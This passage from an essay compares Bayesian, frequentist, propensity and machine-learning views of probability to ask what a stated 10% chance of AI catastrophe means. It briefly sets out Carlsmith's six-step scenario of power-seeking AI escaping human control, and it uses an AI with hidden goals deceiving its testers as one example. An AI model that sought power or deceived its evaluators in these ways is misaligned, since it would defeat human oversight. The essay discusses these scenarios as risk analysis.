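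Jaynes wrote that he was "in no way asserting" that plausibility in human minds has a unique numerical measure, though his readers sometimes make stronger claims about people. De Finetti and Savage accepted that reasonable people with the same evidence can disagree, but Jaynes held that anyone who has the robot's information and reaches a different conclusion has broken one of the requirements. If one person gives AI catastrophe a probability of 1% and another gives it 90%, he would have to say that they have different information or that at least one of them has reasoned badly.

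In the preface, Jaynes also says that Bayesian methods require a model, a list of hypotheses, prior probabilities and the probability of the data under each hypothesis. Nearly all scientific problems go through an exploratory phase in which scientists lack these things, and some never leave it. AI catastrophe looks like a problem in this phase. For such problems, Jaynes recommended maximum entropy, which picks the most evenly spread distribution that fits what is known. But this method still requires a list of possible outcomes, and Jaynes admitted that very vague information may not supply one.

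### Yudkowsky's laws and his warning

Yudkowsky thought like a Bayesian before he read Jaynes. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008), he recalls a puzzle in which a mathematician says that she has two children and that at least one is a boy. The task is to find the probability that both are boys. Yudkowsky answered 1/2. Two boys have a prior probability of 1/4, and their mother would certainly mention a boy. A boy and a girl have a prior of 1/2, but their mother would mention the boy only half the time, so this case also contributes 1/4. Someone told him that the orthodox answer was 1/3, because nobody can know the probability that she would say one thing or the other. Yudkowsky replied that the orthodox answer also assumes such a probability, because it treats a mother of a boy and a girl as certain to mention the boy.

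Rationalists can similarly tell someone who refuses to give AI catastrophe a number that the person is relying on one without admitting it. This reply works for the puzzle because nobody can calculate an answer without that probability. It is weaker against someone who isn't calculating anything, although their actions may still give some evidence of what they believe. For example, someone who would spend nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe presumably doesn't think it is 50% likely.

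At that time Yudkowsky regarded Bayes' theorem as a handy tool. Jaynes's book presented probability theory as "The Rules, inviolable on pain of paradox", and Yudkowsky decided to hold his own work on designing a safe AI to the same standard. He threw out all his earlier plans. So the community learned about both credences and the danger of AI largely from him, which makes the thesis about training hard to test. If rationalists state high catastrophe probabilities more often than other people do, the cause could be what they learned about probability, what they learned about AI, or both.

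Yudkowsky's *Beautiful Probability* (January 2008) borrows an example from Jaynes. One medical researcher plans to stop after 100 patients, and another plans to continue until the cure rate is definitely above 60%. Both stop at 100 patients with 70 cures. Conventional significance tests can treat the two results differently, because the two plans allowed different possible outcomes. For a Bayesian, if the treatment cures a share p of patients, the probability of the data is proportional to p⁷⁰(1 − p)³⁰ in both cases, so both results support the same conclusion about p. Yudkowsky compares Bayesian reasoning to thermodynamics. Nobody can put an ideal heat engine in a car, but the second law still limits every real engine. People likewise have to approximate Bayesian calculations, and in his view an approximation works only to the extent that it comes close to the exact calculation.

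Two months later, in *Probability is in the Mind*, Yudkowsky considered a coin that someone knows to be biased, without knowing which way. A frequentist would say the probability of heads could be anything except 0.5, while Yudkowsky gives it 0.5. A robot with sharp eyes might predict the same toss with 90% accuracy. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no "real probability" of heads, only the probability that each observer's information supports. By the same reasoning, AI catastrophe has no true probability independent of anyone's information.

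In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (July 2008), Yudkowsky advised readers not to invent numbers. He pointed out that a baseball player shouldn't try to catch a ball by calculating a probability distribution over landing spots, because the brain has better methods. "Numbers should come from numbers", he wrote, and events given odds of "one in a thousand" on a gut feeling won't happen one time in a thousand.

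Yudkowsky's main example was an argument about extinction. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophic risks had said there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error in the papers arguing that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, was safe. If there was an error, the speaker gave the collider at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world. Multiplying the two gives a risk of at least one in a million. Yudkowsky accepted that the papers might be wrong but objected to the authority that the numbers gave to a guess. He would rather have debated a general rule banning physics experiments whenever the safety argument might contain a mistake.

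He admitted this left him inconsistent. A lottery machine with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider did. Yet he didn't believe he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. He preferred to leave the inconsistency alone until he could see how to become more accurate. He said this was why his essays used words like "maybe" and "probably" instead of 40% or 70%.

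The theory of ideal reasoners describes how credences should fit together and change, so it doesn't justify the habit of stating them as numbers. It is an empirical question whether a person who turns a feeling into "10%" ends up with something more useful than the feeling. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought the answer was usually no.

### Writing the numbers down

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the practical case for explicit numbers in *The Bayesian Mindset*, which starts from a family of theorems with similar conclusions. Either a person acts as if they give every outcome a probability and a value and pick the option with the highest expected value, or their decisions have some flaw, such as choosing A over B but switching to B when someone adds option C. Karnofsky notes that the theorems are about how people act, so a person can satisfy them without writing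 any probabilities down. The Bayesian mindset is the further choice to write them down, in the hope of making better decisions and having clearer arguments.

The betting method involves turning a vague claim into a prediction that could turn out false, then imagining bets on it to find out how strongly a person believes it. A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Bayesian Mindset* noticed that the opinion in one of Karnofsky's examples came from "pretty much pure intuition", and that the method would work however someone had formed their opinion. Imagining bets can show a person what they believe about AI without adding any evidence about it.

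In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, used explicit credences to estimate the danger from AI in the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith split one route to existential catastrophe by 2070 into six statements and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power: 65%.
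- People have strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
- It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to deploy: 40%.
- Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost control: 40%.
- That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

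The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10%.

The breakdown lets a critic say which step they reject, which they couldn't do if given only the 5% figure. But each of the six inputs is still a judgement, and small changes to them add up. If every input is ten points lower, the result is 1.6%, and if each is ten points higher (with the last capped at 100%), it is 12.7%. Yudkowsky's complaint about the collider also applies, because multiplying the inputs doesn't make up for missing evidence. Carlsmith did argue at length for each input, though, whereas the conference speaker, by Yudkowsky's account, offered little more than the thought that papers are sometimes wrong.

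Explicit credences also restrict how people should expect to change their minds. Carlsmith later described people who became much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4, an AI model released in 2023. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but a coherent person's credence today must equal the average credence they expect to have later. Someone at 5% can therefore expect at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10%, and someone at 1% can expect at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%. Someone who is fairly sure the next few models will frighten them should already be more worried.

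### Alexander's defence

In 2024 Scott Alexander defended the habit in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. His five arguments hardly mention the theorems.

Alexander argues that percentages can express differences that words like "very unlikely" hide. People are very unlikely to reach Pluto by 2050 and very unlikely to reach the Andromeda galaxy, but only reaching Andromeda would require overturning known physics. A space agency may also act differently on a 5% chance than on a 25% chance. Alexander replies to the charge of false precision that people who often use probabilities tend to be well calibrated, meaning that the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. For the best forecasters, even the difference between 20% and 23% is informative. This evidence comes from practised people and from questions whose answers they later learned, so it doesn't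 show that an AI researcher's first attempt at a forecast for 2100 is equally good. But "10%" does tell a listener more about the researcher's opinion than "unlikely" does.

Alexander argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin with an unknown bias, and for a mystery process whose two outcomes somebody has secretly labelled heads and tails. He likewise answers "no" both to whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of studies have examined, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has ever suggested. A listener who wants to know how much evidence supports the answer can ask.

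A listener should often ask how much evidence is behind a credence, because that determines how far new evidence will move it. Suppose two people both give a coin a 50% chance of heads, one because they know it is fair and the other because they think every possible bias is equally likely. After ten heads in a row, the first person still gives heads 50%, while the second gives it 11/12, or about 92%. Two people who both give AI catastrophe 10% can likewise react very differently to the same news.

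The third argument is about Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. Suppose they give Joe Biden's impeachment a 17% chance. Events they call 17% likely happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters would come close to the same figure, and an oil trader would do better in the long run by using it than by using some other number. Alexander sees no reason not to call 17% the probability of impeachment. If somebody has a metaphysical objection, he offers to call it a "shmrobability" instead, and he puts his own shmrobability of AI destroying all humans before 2100 at 20%. The argument is strong for impeachment because the team's record on similar questions supports the number. Nobody has a record on human extinction, so applying the argument to AI requires assuming that forecasting skill carries over to that question.

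Fourth, in reply to people who say that probabilities replace reasoning, Alexander says that they result from it, whether it is a long calculation or a moment's thought. Someone who mentions that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% is referring to Bengio's arguments, just as someone who says "climatologists believe in global warming" is referring to theirs. Alexander is right about how people use the number, but climatologists largely agree, whereas AI experts give widely varying figures, so one expert's figure is much weaker evidence.

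Finally, Alexander denies that AI is a special case. He thinks people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars landings or elections, but that a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He says that if we knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world, the right probability would be 50%, and that anyone who objects to 50% must know something relevant.

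### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

This last step is the weakest in the essay. We can divide the future into three possibilities: AI kills everyone, AI causes a lesser catastrophe, or neither happens. Someone who knows nothing could consider each one separately and give it 50%. Their probabilities would add up to 150%, which leaves them open to a Dutch book. Giving each possibility 1/3 avoids this but lowers the chance that AI kills everyone to 33%, so the answer still depends on how the person lists the possibilities.

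Jaynes's stricter rule was that if a person's information favours none of n exclusive possibilities, each must have probability 1/n, because swapping their labels leaves the problem unchanged. His example is an urn with ten numbered balls, three black and seven white. The probability of drawing a black ball is 3/10, not 1/2, because the information favours no ball over any other but does favour white over black.

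Alexander's mystery process passes this test because he has hidden which outcome is called heads. "AI destroys the world" and "AI doesn't destroy the world" fail it. Anyone who understands them knows that the first describes a drastic event and the second covers everything else that could happen, so swapping the labels would change the problem.

Most of Alexander's argument still holds, because he mentions 50% only to show that nobody is that ignorant about AI, and then lists things that people do know. But he is wrong to infer that everyone who rejects 50% must have evidence for a different number, since they may think that ignorance doesn't determine any number.

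### The Popperian reply

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg answered Alexander on their podcast Increments. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose explanations and try to refute them. In the notes to their episode, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, they say they aren't defending frequentism. They call it "insane" that 50% should mean both "equally likely" and "no idea". In reply to Alexander's argument about language, they say his own usage makes communication harder. They also quote the forecaster Michael Story, who reports that some of the most useful material the British government received during the pandemic explained what was going on rather than forecasting what would happen.

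A "marginal" guarantee of good calibration overall doesn't ensure good calibration on each kind of question, which would take a "conditional" guarantee. This distinction is relevant to the argument from Samotsvety. Suppose a team gives each of 100 events a 17% probability, and 17 of them happen. If 80 of the questions were about politics and 20 about new technology, all 17 could have been political. The team would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its probabilities for technology would have been much too high.

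Masrani set out an alternative to expected value in 2020, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*. Alexander had imagined a president who learns that a flying saucer will land within a day, and had argued that any decision would imply a probability judgement. In Masrani's account, the president thinks of options and criticises them until one is left. The president rejects putting banana plantations on alert, for example, because it would achieve nothing. Masrani used the same method to advise a friend who was unsure about quitting a job. He asked whether the friend could go part-time or take a leave of absence, rather than comparing the expected values of staying and leaving.

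This describes well how people find options, but it is less helpful for choosing between them. The president alerts the military and not the plantations partly because an attack seems more likely than a request for bananas. That comparison can be made without numbers, but a government deciding whether to spend $1 billion or $100 billion on protection against AI needs some idea of how likely the danger is.

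Masrani's strongest objection is to arguments from authority. Toby Ord starts from an expert view that AI has roughly a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines another expert answering that the chance is 0.00001%. If neither expert offers data or arguments, nobody learns anything from the exchange. Alexander could agree, since he treats a stated probability as a pointer to arguments, but then people should judge the matter by the arguments rather than the number.

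Masrani also disputes Yudkowsky's picture of a theory free of paradox. *The Credence Assumption* cites the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. The expected value is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Added in that order, the terms come to about $0.69, but reordering them can give any total. Jaynes allowed infinite sets only as limits of finite ones, and blamed such puzzles on people who don't say which limit they mean. The example is a problem for expected values with unlimited stakes, but not for the probability of extinction by 2100.

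Masrani rejects a theory of knowledge that treats made-up numbers as evidence. Neither rival explanation from the start of this reference fits him well. He researches Bayesian methods in machine learning and prefers them to frequentist ones in many settings, so a lack of Bayesian training doesn't explain his objection. He also takes the danger seriously, and writes that Yudkowsky, Alexander and others persuaded him that unaligned AI deserves time and money.

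### Dissent inside the community

Some rationalists reject the Bayesian theory too. In the LessWrong dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, one participant calls classical frequentism much more correct than "orthodox Jaynesian Bayesianism", partly because the Bayesian theory doesn't account for the limits on how much anyone can compute. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had already argued in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020) that an ideal Bayesian is not a useful model for thinking about either human reasoning or advanced AI.

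Ngo went further in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), criticising the assumption that reasoning is about propositions that are either true or false. For example, "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it implies that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from the centre, which is badly wrong because there are mountains. Ngo thinks people should judge whole models by how close they come to the truth, but admits that nobody has a satisfactory way to measure this.

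Ngo adds that science consists mostly of building models, which Bayesianism barely addresses. A Bayesian measures evidence in bits, and one bit rules out half of the possibilities. If a thousand physicists had each contributed one independent bit on how to unify quantum theory with gravity, they would have cut the possibilities by a factor of about 10³⁰¹. They haven't solved the problem, because the hard part is inventing a theory worth testing. Ngo concludes that Bayesianism covers the special case in which people already have all the relevant hypotheses and one of them is exactly true. Jaynes had said something similar about the exploratory phase. Ngo infers that nobody should be very confident about superintelligence, since nobody has a sophisticated model of it. He also complains that credences don't distinguish rigorous models from vague speculation.

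A commenter defended Bayesianism in detail, arguing that Jaynes's probabilities always belong to a model, so a Bayesian can reason with large models as well as single propositions. The commenter agreed that Bayesianism doesn't explain how to build models, but denied that it gets in the way of building them, and didn't think degrees of truth would help. This seems right as a defence of the mathematics, but it gives less support to a person who states a probability of 10% without having a model.

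They also disagreed about what a forecast of extinction means. Ngo imagines a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. It is unclear whether that includes a future in which genetic engineering has turned people into another species, or one in which they have uploaded their minds to computers. If the friend never thought about these cases, Ngo says, there may be no fact about which ones the sentence covers. The commenter would treat the meaning as another unknown, to which a Bayesian can give probabilities even if no physical fact would ever settle it. Suppose the friend gives 7% to everyone dying and another 3% to everyone uploading. Their probability of "extinction" is 7% if uploading doesn't count and 10% if it does. If they consider the two readings equally likely, the commenter's method gives 8.5%, though a listener would learn more from the two separate figures.

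## Probability as long-run frequency

Many people who learned probability in a statistics course would ask what the 10% in the running example is a percentage of. On the frequency interpretation, a probability is the rate at which an outcome occurs in a long series of similar trials. Writing in 1876 about the share of boys among newborn babies, the English logician John Venn concluded that "probability is nothing but that proportion". This definition works badly for short series. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a coin tossed exactly once would have a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, and no coin tossed an odd number of times could be fair.

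### Von Mises's collective

The Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises avoided this problem by defining probability over endless series. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a lecture from 1940, he calls such a series a collective if it meets two conditions. The share of each outcome must approach a fixed limit as the series goes on. That limit must also stay the same if someone decides whether to count each result by looking only at the earlier ones. For example, a gambler who bets only after three losses in a row must win the same share of bets in the long run as one who bets every time.

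In *The Limits of Numerical Probability*, the economist Hoppe (2007) quotes von Mises's example of a series that fails the second condition. A road has a large stone every mile and a small one every tenth of a mile in between. One stone in ten is large, however far someone walks. But if a walker starts at a large stone and counts only every second stone, one in five is large, so the stones are not a collective.

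The probability of an outcome is its limiting share within a collective, and an outcome that belongs to no collective has no probability. An insurer can record the share of healthy 40-year-old men who die before they turn 41, and this share approximates a probability. Von Mises held that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one man, "has no meaning at all for us". The man may also be a smoker or a miner, and each description puts him in a different collective with a different death rate. Describing him more fully doesn't identify a correct rate, because the class eventually contains only him.

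The blog post *von Mises* (2014) objects that a description that fits only one living person can still define a class that other people could join, and that only a shortage of data stops us from narrowing the class further. This is a good reply for the 40-year-old, since more men like him will come along, but it is weaker for the first century with advanced AI, which nobody can observe twice.

Von Mises also declined to apply his theory to the question of whether Napoleon was a real person or a solar myth. He didn't mind people calling such things probable in conversation, and compared this to the everyday use of "energy", which doesn't fit the physicist's definition but does physics no harm. By this standard, someone can call an AI catastrophe improbable but shouldn't give it a probability of 10% and use that number in calculations. Hoppe quotes his view that "if we know nothing about a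 thing, we cannot say anything about its probability", so von Mises would also have rejected Alexander's claim that total ignorance means a probability of 50%.

The obvious difficulty is that every real series is finite. Taken strictly, the definition gives no probability of death even for a million men, and a coin that lands heads on its first million tosses could still have a limiting share of 1/2. Von Mises answered that geometry uses infinite straight lines although every drawn line has an end. His answer seems reasonable for coins and insured men, because a very long series behaves much like an endless one, but a single century doesn't approximate an endless series of centuries.

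### What a test or an interval guarantees

Most scientists learn the frequency view through statistical methods and never hear of collectives. Suppose half of the patients with an illness recover within a month on the usual treatment. Researchers give 100 patients a new drug, and 60 recover.

The British statistician Ronald Fisher would test the hypothesis that the drug makes no difference, called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one the researchers got. Here it is the probability that 60 or more of 100 patients recover if each has a 50% chance, or about 0.028. Fisher treated a small p-value as evidence against the null hypothesis, because either the hypothesis is false or something unusual has happened.

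Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule for making decisions. Under their method, researchers also name an alternative before the trial, such as that 65% of patients recover on the drug, and choose a cut-off. If they approve the drug when at least 59 patients recover, they will approve a useless drug 4.4% of the time and reject one that achieves 65% about 9% of the time. Neyman and Pearson looked for the rule that makes the second error as rare as possible for a given rate of the first. Under their rule, 60 and 75 recoveries both lead to approval. Fisher would treat 75 as far stronger evidence, because its p-value is below one in a million.

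People often take a p-value of 0.028 to mean that there is a 2.8% chance that the drug is useless. To see why this is wrong, suppose that one in ten of the drugs that researchers test raises the recovery rate to 65% and that the rest do nothing. Exactly 60 recoveries are about 4.4 times as likely with a drug that works as with one that doesn't:

(0.65/0.50)⁶⁰ × (0.35/0.50)⁴⁰ ≈ 4.4.

The odds that the drug works therefore go from 1:9 to about 4.4:9, so about two thirds of drugs with this result are useless. The p-value doesn't account for the share of tested drugs that work, which is needed to calculate the chance that this one does.

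Neyman's confidence interval estimates the recovery rate itself. For the drug trial, the usual formula gives

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100),

or roughly 50% to 70%. As with Kass's interval, the 95% is the success rate of the procedure over endless repetitions, and it can differ a lot from the credence that a sensible person would have in one particular interval.

Von Mises gives a clear example of the gap. Someone draws a number at random between 0 and an unknown limit below 1. The number will be more than a tenth of the limit 90% of the time, so anyone who always says that the limit is between the number drawn and ten times that number will be right 90% of the time. If the number is 0.5, the interval runs from 0.5 to 5 and is certain to contain the limit. If the number is 0.02, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.2, and a person who began by thinking every limit from 0 to 1 equally likely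 should have a credence of only 59% that the interval contains the limit.

Von Mises still thought Bayes' theorem gave a complete answer whenever the prior was itself a known frequency, as with the one drug in ten. He thought Neyman's method was useful when nobody knew the prior. His book *Probability, Statistics and Truth* also places Fisher's tests within the frequency theory, as long as people interpret them correctly.

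### Why the 10% sounds like a mistake

A student who writes that a drug's true recovery rate has a 95% probability of lying between 50% and 70% will lose marks in many statistics courses. The student learns that the rate is a fixed number, that a hypothesis is either true or false, and that probabilities describe how often a procedure gives a particular result when it is repeated. After a few years of this, "AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100" sounds like the same error, because there will be only one twenty-first century and it will either contain a catastrophe or not.

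*Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis* (Matloff, 2025) records an argument on X about a similar case. Arman Oganisian asked how a frequentist would answer a doctor who wants the probability that one particular patient will relapse within a year. Norm Matloff, a committed frequentist, would tell the doctor that a certain percentage of people like this patient relapse, but that unknown factors could make this case very different. Oganisian replied that the doctor hadn't asked about other people. He thought the only other valid frequentist answer was that the probability is either 0% or 100% and we will find out in a year. Matloff rejected that answer as wrong.

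Matloff is right that frequentists don't have to talk this way. The classroom rule is about hypotheses and fixed quantities, such as the drug's true recovery rate. A relapse next year is a future outcome, and frequentists routinely predict those by fitting a model to earlier outcomes. A catastrophe by 2100 is also a future outcome, but frequentists have no earlier outcomes to fit a model to. They can soundly object that nobody has the data for a 10%, which is a weaker objection than calling the sentence meaningless.

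### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Frequentist methods can handle an event that has never happened, provided it has had chances to happen. Suppose 100 patients take a drug and none has a fatal reaction. If each patient's risk is p, the probability of no deaths among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100 patients the bound is 3%. With no patients, (1 − p)⁰ is 1 for every p, so the data can't rule out any risk up to 100%. A Bayesian who considers all values of p equally likely would be 95% sure, even with no patients, that the risk is below 95%, but that bound comes entirely from the prior.

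Even a record with no failures is weaker evidence of safety than people might expect. The 3% is a bound on the risk to each patient, and at that risk the chance of at least one death among the next 100 patients is about 95%. In general, after n trials without a failure, we can't rule out a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next n.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and equally risky. The guarantees that machine learning researchers get from test data similarly assume that future cases resemble past ones. If each released AI system counted as a trial, a thousand releases without a catastrophe would give an upper bound of 0.3% per release. But newer systems are more capable than older ones, and the danger that worries people comes from that difference, so the bound may not apply to them. Extinction poses a further problem, because anyone alive to count the releases will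 count zero extinctions, even if each release had carried a 50% chance of one.

### Choosing what to count

If an event has no series of its own, we can use the rate from a reference class. But as Venn noted, everything belongs to many classes at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives the example of a man's chance of living to 80. He is also a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the survival rate differs across most of these classes.

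The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This advice fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose 80% of non-smokers live to 80, but only 40% of people with a certain heart condition do. If few non-smokers have the condition, these figures are compatible with almost any survival rate for those who do. Reichenbach thought no formula could settle such cases and that the only remedy was to collect data on people who belong to both classes.

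AI is a case of this kind. It is a technology, and hardly any technology has come close to wiping out humanity. It may also become a competitor more capable than humans, and many species have died out after a more capable competitor arrived. Nobody has data on technologies that are also more capable competitors, so if we follow Reichenbach's advice, we should draw no conclusion. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the lack of a good reference class to argue against AI risk estimates.

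Bayesians reply that choosing a reference class is itself a judgement, so frequencies are as subjective as priors. In the debate on X, the biostatistician Frank Harrell called the objectivity of frequentist methods an "old illusion". Matloff had argued earlier that researchers can use data to check frequentist assumptions but can't check feelings. His argument is a good defence of frequencies in medicine, where a hospital with 10,000 patient records can try several ways of grouping half the patients and see which best predicts outcomes for the other half. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophe, so comparing it with past technologies relies on judgement as much as stating a prior of 1% does.

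The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability that gives people guidance. Subjective Bayesians can avoid it by allowing any coherent credence, but then their theory doesn't help people choose one. To defend a credence of 10% to somebody else, they will need to say which past cases are relevant and why.

### Rain, an asteroid and an election

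Tomorrow happens only once, but forecasters have issued rain forecasts on thousands of days, so we can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days when they said 30%. *Practical foundations for probability* (Höltgen, 2024) shows why this kind of accuracy is useful. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting wet causes 3. If the chance of rain is p, the expected annoyance is 1 − p with an umbrella and 3p without one, so the umbrella is worth carrying when p is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that it rains on the stated share of days at each forecast level, following this rule will lead to less total annoyance than using any other threshold, whether or not the weather is truly random. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains one day in five, someone who says 20% every day is perfectly calibrated,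 but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

An asteroid strike looks much less repeatable. In February 2025, NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 3%, and within a week cut it to almost nothing. NASA calculated the figure by working out which orbits fitted the telescope readings and how many of those orbits met the Earth. The repetition is in the readings, which astronomers have made often enough to know how large the errors usually are. Von Mises treated every physical measurement as a member of a collective. A strict follower of his would still refuse to say that this particular asteroid had a 3% probability of hitting us, but the number rests on known error rates and well-tested physics.

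Long-run frequencies are harder to apply to elections. In the comments under *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, one person doubted that presidential elections are repeated samples like spins of a roulette wheel. Another replied that forecasters can treat elections as comparable once they allow for the relevant differences, and that a whole industry does so. There have been only about 20 American presidential elections since the late 1940s, so the forecasts depend heavily on which differences the forecasters allow for, although each election tests the method again.

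Another commenter described how engineers estimate the risk of a spacecraft that has never flown. They list every way it could fail, look up how often each part has failed elsewhere, and combine the rates into an estimate with a wide margin of error. Carlsmith's six-step estimate of the danger from AI has a similar structure, but nobody has counted failures for any of the six steps.

So the frequency view gives a firm probability for rain, an indirect one for the asteroid and a less reliable one for the election. It gives none for AI catastrophe, because there is no record of whether earlier forecasts came true, no agreed physics and no table of component failures.

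### A long run of different events

Matloff proposes a looser kind of long run. A gambler with a 0.22 chance of winning may never face the same situation again, but over a lifetime will face many different situations in which the chance is about 0.22. Matloff compares this to tossing a different fair coin each time. Harrell is unpersuaded and points out that a good poker player estimates the chance of winning the current hand against particular opponents.

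Neyman had suggested something similar for confidence intervals, as von Mises reports in a footnote. The problems a statistician works on don't have to form a collective. If someone uses 95% intervals to estimate a drug's effect today and a crop's yield tomorrow, about 95% of their intervals will still contain the true value in the long run, as long as the statistical model is correct in each case.

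On Matloff's account, a frequentist can interpret "10% chance of AI catastrophe" by grouping it with the many other statements to which the speaker gives 10%, about a tenth of which should come true. But this is more a claim about the speaker than about AI. A good overall record can't show that the figure for AI is right, as with the team whose 17% forecasts came true only in politics.

Matloff says that we all have priors and act on them, and objects only to using them in research that affects the public. On this view, a safety researcher could use a private 10% probability of catastrophe to choose a career, but shouldn't publish it as a scientific result. Some people who dislike published catastrophe probabilities may hold a similar view, which is compatible with thinking that the numbers mean something.

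### Propensities

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted objective probabilities for single events because quantum physics seems to need them. Physicists say that a particular radium atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years, and they don't mean this as anyone's opinion. Popper proposed in 1957 that a probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of an experimental set-up. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already described a die as having a "would-be", comparable to a person's habit.

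In Popper's first version, a propensity is the tendency of a repeatable set-up to produce a certain long-run frequency. This is close to von Mises's theory and is of as little use for events in a century that can't be repeated. In 1990 Popper gave propensities to whole physical situations, including ones that occur only once. On this view, the world as it is now could have a real tendency of some strength towards an AI catastrophe, whatever anyone believes.

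The present world may have a propensity to produce an AI catastrophe, but we would have no way to measure it. Physicists know the propensity of one radium atom to decay because they have watched very many others do so. We can't observe other copies of the present world, and a single outcome would tell us little, since both a catastrophe and its absence are compatible with a propensity of 10%. For this reason, the philosopher Donald Gillies called single-case propensities metaphysical. On this view, a person who says 10% is guessing at a hidden quantity, and the guess is itself a credence.

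Propensities also fit poorly with learning from evidence. The philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out in 1985 that a sick patient may have a tendency to test positive, but a positive test has no tendency to have come from a sick patient. Bayes' theorem needs probabilities in both directions. An AI system with hidden goals might likewise have a propensity to deceive its testers, but no propensity runs from the deception back to the goals. Someone who wants to know how likely hidden goals are, given the deception, has to use credences or find a series of similar deceptive systems and count how many had hidden goals.

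## What machine learning training teaches about evidence

Many people who build AI systems would also ask what the 10% is a percentage of, but usually not because of training in p-values. Machine learning students spend far more time on held-out test data, benchmarks and guarantees about future errors than on calculating p-values. Most of this training links probability to repeated events as strongly as a statistics course does, but it gives students different reasons to doubt a probability of catastrophe.

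### Held-out data

A machine learning student typically starts with a set of examples, such as labeled photographs, then trains a model on some of them and tests it on the rest. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the simple trick that the whole field depends on. Researchers can do whatever they like with the training set, and they compete to do best on the test set. They call a test set a benchmark when many teams compete on it.

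Courses teach the same routine. *Model Evaluation*, a set of slides, gives "the modern recipe" as a random split with at least 500 test examples. In notes for a University of Edinburgh course, Murray and Onken (2019) tell students to use the test set to report how well their chosen model is likely to do on future data, and not to try out many alternatives on it. *Model Evaluation* also covers the classic problem that someone who runs enough significance tests will find something striking by chance, and its simple answer is not to run many.

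Statisticians used held-out data long before machine learning became popular, and lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University mention its "old history in statistics". Machine learning differs from statistics mostly in emphasis. With held-out data, a researcher estimates how often a model is wrong on new cases instead of calculating a p-value.

Researchers can publish benchmark results without a significance test. Some papers include a checklist on which researchers state whether they report error bars or similar information. In November 2026, *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, answered yes for every figure and table. *UGG* (2026), a paper on a generative model of geometry, answered no and explained that it reports standard benchmark scores on several datasets. These two examples don't show which answer is more common.

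Some researchers want stricter standards. Herrmann (2024) warns that some machine learning research doesn't replicate, and quotes Popper's remark that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". Popper was writing about experimental results, but a student who accepts his remark may also distrust a probability for an event that can happen only once.

### Hoeffding's bound

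A test score comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a model h gives the answer h(x) to an input x, and the correct answer is y. The loss ℓ is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. The expected loss is the average loss over D, the distribution that the examples come from:

L(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], for a random pair (x, y) from D.

With this choice of loss, L(h) is the model's true error rate. Nobody can observe it directly, so a researcher calculates the average loss on n test examples instead. The guarantee assumes that each example is an independent draw from D and that the model will face the same D when people use it. Under this assumption, an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance of a misleading test:

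P(|test average − L(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

To get within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, we set ε to 0.02 and the right-hand side to 0.05. Then

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) = 3.69 / 0.0008 ≈ 4,600.

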